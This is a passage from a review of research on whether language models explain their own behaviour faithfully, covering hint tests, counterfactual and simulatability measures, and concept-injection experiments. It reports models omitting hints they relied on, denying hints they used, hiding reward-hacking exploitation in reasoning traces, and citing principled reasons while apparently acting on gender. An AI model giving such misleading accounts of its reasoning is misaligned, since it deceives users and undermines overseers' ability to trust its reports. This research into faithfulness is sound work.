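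For 36 + 59, they found two main paths. In the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 fed into features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. In the exact path, which dealt only with the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated the memorised fact that such a sum ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

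The researchers also traced how Claude produced the answer in the conversation where it said it had carried the 1. They found the same features active, so posing the sum in words had not made Claude switch to the schoolbook method.

The explanation was partly right, because Claude used a memorised fact about 6 and 9. But it left out the rough estimate, and the researchers found no sign of the carrying it described. Their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, but they checked some of the features by changing them. In one text, Claude used the same fact about 6 and 9 to predict that a journal citation would be from 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the fact for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

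Claude was asked about its method in the same conversation, so stored values from the calculation were available when it wrote its explanation, but the explanation was still wrong. The researchers' account, that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately, is very close to the sceptical argument. Still, this is one sum, and imitation was especially likely to produce the schoolbook method because it is such a standard answer, whereas people give more varied reasons for recommending a book.

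### What training rewards

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that nothing in standard training pushes a model to develop an accurate picture of itself. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, which mainly requires knowledge of the outside world, and common post-training methods reward good answers. Neither checks whether the model can accurately predict how it would behave in a separate conversation.

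Training on long tasks may be an exception. In a blog post about *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne suggests that such training could reward some self-knowledge, because a model that knows its strengths can choose a better strategy. But for a model, knowing that it is bad at geometry is different from knowing why it wrote a particular sentence, and only the first would obviously help with a long task.

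Developers could also reward accurate self-reports directly. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training a model to report its own activations, such as the value of a particular neuron at a particular word. The sceptical argument about training therefore applies to ordinary models but may not apply to models trained this way. Even in ordinary models, a lack of reward doesn't prove a lack of ability, since Qwen detected injected concepts without being trained to do so.

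Post-training may also favour convincing explanations, whether or not they are faithful. A person rating an explanation can judge whether it sounds sensible but usually cannot see what caused the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and raters may respond in the same way.

### Hints that change the answer

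Some of the best-known evidence for the sceptical view comes from planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to difficult reasoning tasks. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written step-by-step reasoning.

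In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to write a reasoning trace before answering. They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate that a trace was complete. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When models learned through such training to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

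Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He gave each one 498 questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer, and counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. He used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the reasoning traces from these cases, and it classified 69.7% of them as acknowledging that the model relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

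These figures are higher than Chen's, but the two sets are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient and that the model may have changed. The choice of judge also made a large difference within his study. In a second method, he counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain phrases, and had a panel of three models judge only the remaining traces.

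| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

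The results for the professor hint probably differ because the two methods count different things. The professor appeared in almost every trace, but Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning in the trace relied on the professor's opinion. A model could mention that opinion and then present its answer as the result of independent work. A persuaded person might do something similar, and Claude Sonnet 4 found models least likely to acknowledge the two hints that involved social pressure.

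Users often see only the final answer, which mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning trace did. A rough keyword count found mentions in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Many newer commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which makes this difference harder for outsiders to check.

These results support distrust, but they only partly support the sceptical argument. A trace comes before the answer and helps to produce it, so it isn't an explanation invented afterwards. Leaving out an influence is also different from giving a false reason in reply to a direct question, although *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports cases in which models denied seeing hints they had used. When a trace mentions a hint and the answer doesn't, lack of access can't explain the omission, because the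 model had the relevant information in text.

### Predicting what would change the answer

A model can also explain a decision by saying what would have changed it. Suppose it predicts that a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and says it would have predicted low risk at 110. Anyone can check this by giving it the same description with a blood pressure of 110 in a new conversation.

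Mayne and colleagues ran this counterfactual test on seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether houses cost more than $1.5 million, or whether patients had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every possible combination and find the smallest change that would really reverse it. They then measured how far the model overshot:

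excess distance = (distance from the original case to the model's proposed case) − (distance from the original case to the nearest case that reverses the prediction)

A score of 0 means the model found the smallest change, and a score of 1 would mean it overshot by the full width of the dataset.

When the researchers simply asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough to reverse the prediction, it proposed the largest house the dataset allowed. That change would work for almost any judge of house prices, so we learn little about o3 from it.

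When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually made changes that were too small. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change in only 14.9% of cases, and no model found it in more than 32% of cases on any task.

The researchers checked for simpler explanations of the failures. The predictions were fairly stable, since 91.4% of Llama's failed changes still failed when the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways. The reasoning models picked the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time, so difficulty with the distance measure couldn't explain their failures. In 30 reasoning traces, the larger DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own behaviour, and often wrote about the decision as if another system had made it. Telling it to do so raised its success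 rate on houses only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

This is a demanding test, and people might also struggle to say exactly how big a house would have to be before they valued it at $1.5 million. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found more encouraging results with ordinary text. They asked ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to edit a film review or a pair of sentences just enough to change their own classification of it. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

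The two findings are compatible, because changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would change almost any reader's verdict. Larger models may be better at editing reviews without knowing more about themselves. Comparing a model's edits with those of a different model would help to separate editing skill from self-knowledge, as Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers did for people.

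Kalyvas and colleagues also found that, in 12 of 20 settings, edits worked best when the model made them in the same conversation as its original classification. This is weak evidence against Sarkar's argument that explaining within the same conversation makes no difference to whether an explanation is grounded in the original process, because the earlier conversation also gave the model more text to work from. Another result favours the sceptics, since requiring models to name the key reason for their classification before editing made their explanations less faithful. Their edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important, but were less likely to change the classification.

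Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied a situation closer to the bookshop. Small open models chose between short profiles of people or films and said what was missing from one they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. For other complaints, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. In three models choosing among four options, this made the model switch to the rejected option more often than an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), so some of the stated reasons may have mattered. The effect did not clearly recur in three other models, or when the original three had six options.

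Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests can settle whether a model's explanations are faithful. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because of a comma. It may also ignore the edited text and rely on what it learned in training. Mayne's rewordings and Rastogi's irrelevant sentences address some of these problems, but a single failed edit is still weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

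### What the argument implies for persuasion

None of these experiments asked a model why it had flattered or reassured someone or cited a statistic, so applying their results to persuasion is an inference. It depends mostly on the claim that models imitate human reasons. People usually say they comforted someone out of empathy or simplified something for clarity. If models learned to explain themselves from such accounts, they may cite empathy and clarity because those are the respectable human reasons, even if the actual cause was a habit from post-training or the order of the options.

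The student who wrote about depression and coursework, for example, might ask why the model cited statistics. The model would probably reply that it wanted the student to feel less alone, which is a good reason and one a kind person might have. But the model may have cited them because raters preferred answers with statistics, in which case its reply would sound the same.

Models have also learned from sales manuals and books on influence, which recommend admitting a small flaw to gain a buyer's trust. If the shopper asked the bookshop assistant to analyse its remark as a sales trainer would, it might well give that reason instead of balance. We would have no more reason to believe this admission of manipulation than the claim of balance, because the model could be imitating what people have written about selling in either case.

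The inference is weaker when the cause is in the conversation, such as an instruction in the system prompt. It is stronger for influences that people rarely mention, such as the order of the books, or that do not appear in the text, such as raters' preferences. If the assistant always expressed its reservation about whichever book came second, a sceptic would expect it to keep saying it wanted to give a balanced picture, even after the shop reversed the order.

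## The case that models' explanations are imperfect but informative

The bookshop assistant said it had mentioned the saga's slow pace to give a balanced picture. A customer can draw predictions from that claim, even though they can't compare it with the model's activations. If balance was the reason, the assistant should also mention a drawback of the sea story when someone asks about that book alone. Anyone could count how often such predictions come true over many conversations.

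Researchers who defend models' explanations mostly argue that an explanation deserves trust to the extent that reading it helps people predict the model's behaviour, even if it isn't a transcript of the computation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this as a functional view of what makes an explanation useful.

An explanation can pass this test even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. A reader who believes Claude's account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict that it will answer 95, and would be misled only where the schoolbook method and Claude's own method give different results. Sceptics can fairly call that a weakness of the test, but its supporters could reply that most users want to know what the model would do if their case were slightly different.

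*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested language models' explanations by having people read an explanation and guess the model's answers to related questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the same model to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, its explanation has misled the reader, even though its answer about dolphins was right. Models often misled readers like this in the 2023 experiments, and the explanations that sounded most plausible were not the ones that best helped readers predict the model's answers. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more informative.

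### Measuring what an explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough defence of models' explanations so far. Harry Mayne also led the more sceptical study in which models failed to find the smallest change that would reverse their decisions. The two results are compatible, because a model's explanation can correctly identify a patient's age as a factor even if the model can't identify the exact age at which its answer would change.

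In a blog post about the research, Mayne and colleagues say they are testing whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, regardless of whether its text helped produce the answer. This avoids Sarkar's objection that explanations are new text written afterwards, because such text can still describe the reasoning accurately.

They also wanted a test that would keep working as models improved. Planting a hint can reveal an unfaithful explanation only if the hint changes the model's answer, and the newest commercial models had largely stopped following such hints. Anthropic dropped this kind of test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it still works on some models, including those Young tested.

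The new test has five steps:

1. The model under test reads a short description, such as a patient's medical details, answers a question with two possible answers, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar description from the same dataset, differing in no more than two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original description and answer and guesses how the first model will answer for the new description.
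4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The first model answers for the new description, which shows whether each guess was right.

The researchers repeat this for many pairs of descriptions and calculate a score, which they call Normalized Simulatability Gain:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose the predictor guesses correctly in 70 of 100 cases without explanations and in 79 with them. The explanations have removed a net 9 of its 30 errors, so the gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they caused more errors than they removed. Dividing by the original number of errors makes gains comparable between predictors with different starting accuracy, because a predictor that is already right 90% of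 the time can improve by only 10 points.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs. The questions were whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a bank customer would accept an offer, and whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Five models, usually different from the ones tested, acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged the predictors' results.

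Explanations helped predictors for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also fairly small. It was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, more capable models were not consistently better. Explanations written for users helped predictors more than the Qwen models' reasoning traces did, perhaps because the traces were about five times as long and the relevant points were harder to find.

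Sceptics argue that nothing in ordinary training makes models explain themselves accurately. The researchers checked this with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. The gain stayed flat or fell during pre-training but rose during post-training. The result covers only one family, and nobody knows which part of post-training caused the rise, but it suggests that training can improve explanations even when it isn't designed to.

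### Where the gain comes from

Some of the gain has little to do with insight into the model. Without an explanation, predictors expected too many changes. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20.4%. An explanation could have had part of this effect just by making the original answer sound firm. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made fewer such mistakes without explanations, and explanations removed just under a quarter of their errors, compared with about a third for the three weaker predictors. An attentive reader may therefore learn somewhat less from explanations than the headline figures suggest.

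A model may also be a poor substitute for a human reader. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that models asked to predict a classifier's output often seemed to solve the classification problem themselves and make little use of the explanations. Even without examples or explanations, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy that predictors reach without explanations, so this shortcut doesn't inflate their scores, but it could hide the value of a good explanation that the predictor ignored.

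When Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with meaningless labels, the explanations that scored best revealed which category each label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. An explanation that improves predictions therefore contains useful information, but that information may not be about the model's reasons.

The gain also varied widely by subject. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. In a smaller test using questions about social stereotypes, the gains for two models were 9.4% and 2.9%. Models' explanations of their medical judgements were much more informative than their explanations of value-laden choices. Explanations of persuasion may be closer to those of value-laden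 choices, since they often involve motives that can look good or bad.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Averages can hide individual explanations that are badly wrong. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. Among the ten models with a reported rate, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4% and GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. An explanation can meet this definition even if the predictors would have been wrong without it, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

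In one case, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the two male doctors, male executive and other man in the car. Or it could swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle against taking active measures that cause harm.

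The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else the same. Both models now chose to swerve, against the principles they had just stated. Each model spared the women in both versions, but neither had given gender as its reason. A reader who believed either explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

Each model answered each version only once, so the reversals could be partly due to chance, although chance is less likely to explain why two models reversed in the same way. The case matters for persuasion because the stated reason was a respectable principle that people often cite, while the apparent cause was one few would want to admit. A reader could not have detected this mismatch from either explanation.

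Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to put into words how they use the features most relevant to the task. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two descriptions differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. In the breast cancer task, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the descriptions differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Such explanations therefore don't seem to result mainly from models hiding social bias.

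Randomness in the models' answers isn't the main reason their explanations fall short, either. The explanations left out much of the information that could have helped the predictors. A model that gives different answers to the same question can't be fully predictable, so the researchers estimated how well a perfect predictor could do. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 77.8%, and its explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

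A model's confidence gave some indication of which explanations to trust. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when it rated its confidence as high, compared with 8.9 when it rated it as medium. The other commercial models showed the same pattern, but smaller open models were inconsistent. High confidence did not mean that an answer was more likely to be correct.

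### An observer test for machines

These results don't show that a model explains itself better than a stranger could. Mayne and colleagues tested this with a version of Nisbett and Bellows's observer test, replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation would help, the substitutes should have helped as much as the originals.

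| Family of the model being predicted | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the differences were statistically significant. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Another model that had seen the question and the answer could have provided most of what predictors learned from an explanation, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

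One example shows where the remaining few points can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a poorly paid saleswoman with a degree would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 cited her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet cited her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the second description, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

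Explanations can therefore contain information specific to the model that wrote them. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that the model has information about its own states that an outside observer would lack even with the same inputs and outputs. But their observers worked from only one of the model's answers. Morris and colleagues' human observers were a much tougher comparison because they had seen every choice.

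The model could also have this advantage without looking back at how it reached its answer. Sonnet may generally associate low pay with resignations, and this association could shape its prediction and its explanation separately. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that models may simply have learned facts about themselves in training.

Access to reasoning traces is less likely to account for the advantage. The Gemma models had a small advantage even though they don't produce traces. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's own explanations still beat Sonnet's by 8.9 points.

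### Predicting one's own answers

A fairer test would let the observer study the model first. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward* through fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of facts about its own behaviour, such as whether it would continue a number sequence with an odd or even number, or choose the option that made more money. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first one, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

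Each model had to describe a property of an answer without writing the answer out. Llama 3.1 70B was right about its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, was right about Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own answers 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%.

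The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7% of the time. It was therefore not just repeating memorised facts about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulating itself: it works out internally what it would answer, then identifies the property in question, such as the answer's second letter. That would be a form of privileged access, but it would reveal what the model would do rather than why. Similarly, the shopkeeper could correctly say, "I'd have recommended the sea story to you too," without knowing what made it appealing.

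The ability also had limits. Before the special training, models did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their own story, or the length of their own reply. Self-simulation would explain these failures, because a model can't work out a whole page internally before writing its first word. These limits matter for persuasion because a persuasive message is closer to a film review than to a single number.

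Models predicted their own sycophancy no better than an outside observer did. Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict if it would abandon its answer when a user said, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, given the same training, predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so both models' predictions were informative.

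Some researchers consider even the positive results too weak to establish introspection. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Song and colleagues argue that a model should have to beat every outside method that needs no more computation, not just one. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes a test in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgements matched the probabilities they assigned to the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

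### Reporting what mattered in a decision

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for something closer to a reason. Adam Morris, one of the researchers, had used the same approach with colleagues to study people choosing homes. Unlike with people, the researchers could give the models preferences, so they knew the right answer.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was buying a flat, for instance, and Thor a refrigerator. The options differed in five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

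Through fine-tuning, the models learned to choose much as the characters would. The researchers asked them in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so the models couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices. The reported weights correlated with those estimated from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a flat couldn't explain the result.

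The researchers next trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, the correlations rose by a similar amount, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense may explain some of the accuracy on these new characters, since an outsider could also guess what Jean Valjean would look for in a breakfast cereal. But the improvement shows that training the models to report one set of weights helped them report others.

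These scores are similar to those of Morris and colleagues' human participants, and the conditions were similarly favourable. The question named all five attributes, so the models only had to rate them. A shopper who asks why the assistant mentioned the saga's pace provides no such list, and the assistant might not think of the true cause.

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning a model to choose low ceilings may also have made it more likely to say that it likes them, without any introspection. That may not matter to a user who only wants to know what the model will choose, but it does matter if the model's behaviour later changes and its description doesn't.

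### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

When developers train a model to explain its recorded behaviour, the training also changes the model, so its explanations could end up describing an earlier version. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that, under certain conditions, the explanations instead followed the model's new behaviour, even though every training example described the old behaviour.

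The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained a separate copy for each of three tasks. The first two tested for sycophancy. One used multiple-choice questions with a hint to test whether the model would give in to the suggested answer. The other used Reddit stories whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly, and tested whether the model judged people more kindly when they told their own story. In the third task, the model decided whether to refuse a request from someone with a stated role, such as a sex-education teacher. Each time, the model had to say whether its response would change without the hint, the first-person framing or the role, and what the new response would be.

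During training, the researchers also penalised the model for departing from its original answers. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat, so in some cases the correct explanation for the original model was wrong for the trained one. In these cases, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour rather than the old 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. The researchers call this introspective coupling.

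On the hint task too, an outside observer did less well than the model itself. The model's explanations matched its own current behaviour about 88% of the time, compared with 78.5% for another copy of Qwen trained specifically to explain that behaviour. The new behaviour was therefore not simply easier to describe.

The researchers also found some evidence inside the model by copying activations from one prompt to another and measuring the effects on the answer and on the explanation. Copies that shifted one tended to shift the other in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that training led the explanation to draw on some of the same processing as the answer, which is what sceptics say is missing in ordinary models. The link was much weaker, and held in only one direction, for the answer the model would have given without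 the hint.

The explanations even tracked changes in the model's behavior after training on other material. In one experiment, the researchers added warm, empathetic replies to the training data, a change known to make models more sycophantic. The model's answers and explanations shifted together, although none of the added examples contained an explanation. In another experiment, they trained the model on answers to nonsense science questions that could not have appeared in its earlier training. Its explanations correctly described how a hint would affect its answers to those questions 90.5% of the time.

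These results depended on special training. Before it, Qwen gave the correct explanation only 14 to 18% of the time, even with examples. The effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty for changing behaviour, and it collapsed when too many of the training explanations were wrong for the current model. Guo and colleagues can't yet fully explain when it occurs. They also trained and tested each model on a single type of question, and told it which influence to consider. A model that can say whether a hint swayed it when asked about that hint may still fail to mention it when simply asked why it gave its answer.

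### From answers to wording

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with only a few possible answers. For example, when a model predicts whether someone has heart disease, a predictor can guess the model's answer correctly half the time. But a user who asks about a persuasive tactic wants to know why the model chose certain words out of countless alternatives. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their measure to free text is still an open problem. They also varied only the facts in each description, so their test couldn't detect the effects of order, tone or phrasing.

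In an early attempt with longer texts, Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles or give medical advice, and explain how it had done so. They split each explanation into separate points and checked whether those points held for new inputs, rather than expecting a reader to predict the exact wording. If one point was that a summary should include the key event and important quotations, for example, the model's summary of another article should include them too.

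For news summaries, 81 to 89% of the points in the models' explanations held, depending on whether the model explained itself before or after writing. For medical advice, only 51 to 59% did. The news result is less impressive than it looks, because anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event. Limpijankit and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the summaries without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations added. The medical figures are less certain, since the model that split the explanations into points did so correctly only 57% of the time.

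In their refusal task, Guo and colleagues avoided the problem of exact wording by letting the model reply freely and having another model classify each reply as a refusal or not. Researchers could study tactics the same way, by recording whether a reply contains a statistic, a compliment or a reservation. When a model says it cited depression statistics to make a student feel less alone, a predictor could guess whether it would cite them to a calm student who was only curious about the subject. Comparing the accuracy of those guesses with that of guesses made without the explanation, and of guesses based on another model's explanation, would show whether the stated reason was informative to the student. None of these studies ran that experiment.

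## Whether a model can detect its own internal states

Sceptics and defenders agree that models' explanations are sometimes accurate, but disagree about whether any of that accuracy comes from models detecting their own activations. To test this, researchers alter a model's activations and check whether its description of itself changes to match.

### A strict and a lighter definition

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective. The first three are accuracy, grounding, and internality. A description is grounded if it would have been different had the state been different. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to do so is accurate but not grounded. Internality means that the state influences the description inside the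 network, not through text the model has already written. A model that rereads its own odd replies and concludes that someone has tampered with it doesn't meet this condition.

The fourth condition, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register the state as its own before describing it. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any answer, and then write "love" because the push has made that the most likely next word. The sentence is true and depends on the internal state, but the model need not have registered that state before writing the word. Lindsey instead asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, since a push towards "love" doesn't by itself make "yes" a likely answer. He accepts that this gives only indirect evidence.

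Comșa and Shanahan require only two things for introspection: the report must be accurate, and the state must have helped cause it. In their positive example, they set a low temperature for Gemini Pro 1.0 and asked the model to estimate it. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model answered that its temperature was probably low, because its recent replies had been consistent and unsurprising. (With the temperature set high, it denied having such a setting.) Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had shaped the replies the model used to infer it. Lindsey's internality condition would exclude this case.

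By the lighter definition, the bookshop assistant could introspect by rereading its remark about the saga and concluding that it had favoured the sea story. That might be useful, but the shopper could do the same. Only introspection in the stricter sense would give the shopper information that isn't in the transcript.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it processes text. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. The result is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents bread. Researchers then add it at one layer of the network:

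new activations = original activations + strength × concept vector

A model steered this way tends to bring up bread. Concept injection uses the same technique to test self-reports:

1. The researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
2. On those trials, he adds a concept vector from just before the question until the end of the answer. On the others, he adds nothing.
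3. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. Another model grades the answer. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

The order matters in the last step because a model that had already written about bread could work out the rest from its own words.

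Lindsey injected vectors for 50 randomly chosen words into Claude Opus 4.1. At the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network, the model succeeded in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often.

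Claude still usually failed. When Lindsey injected "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Even successful answers often included details that nobody could check, such as how intense the thought felt.

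Other researchers have repeated the test on models whose weights anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, used 500 in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
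| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusals weakened | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the Qwen and Llama figures come from the best layer and leave out incoherent answers, while the Gemma figures come from a fairly weak injection. A stronger injection raised ordinary Gemma's detection rate to about 39%.

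Post-training seems both to create this ability and to hide some of it. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo, Macar and colleagues found that the ability to tell the difference appeared after the model was trained to prefer better answers over worse ones, but not after it was trained only to imitate good answers. But post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, and Gemma detected far more injections after the researchers removed the activation pattern behind its refusals.

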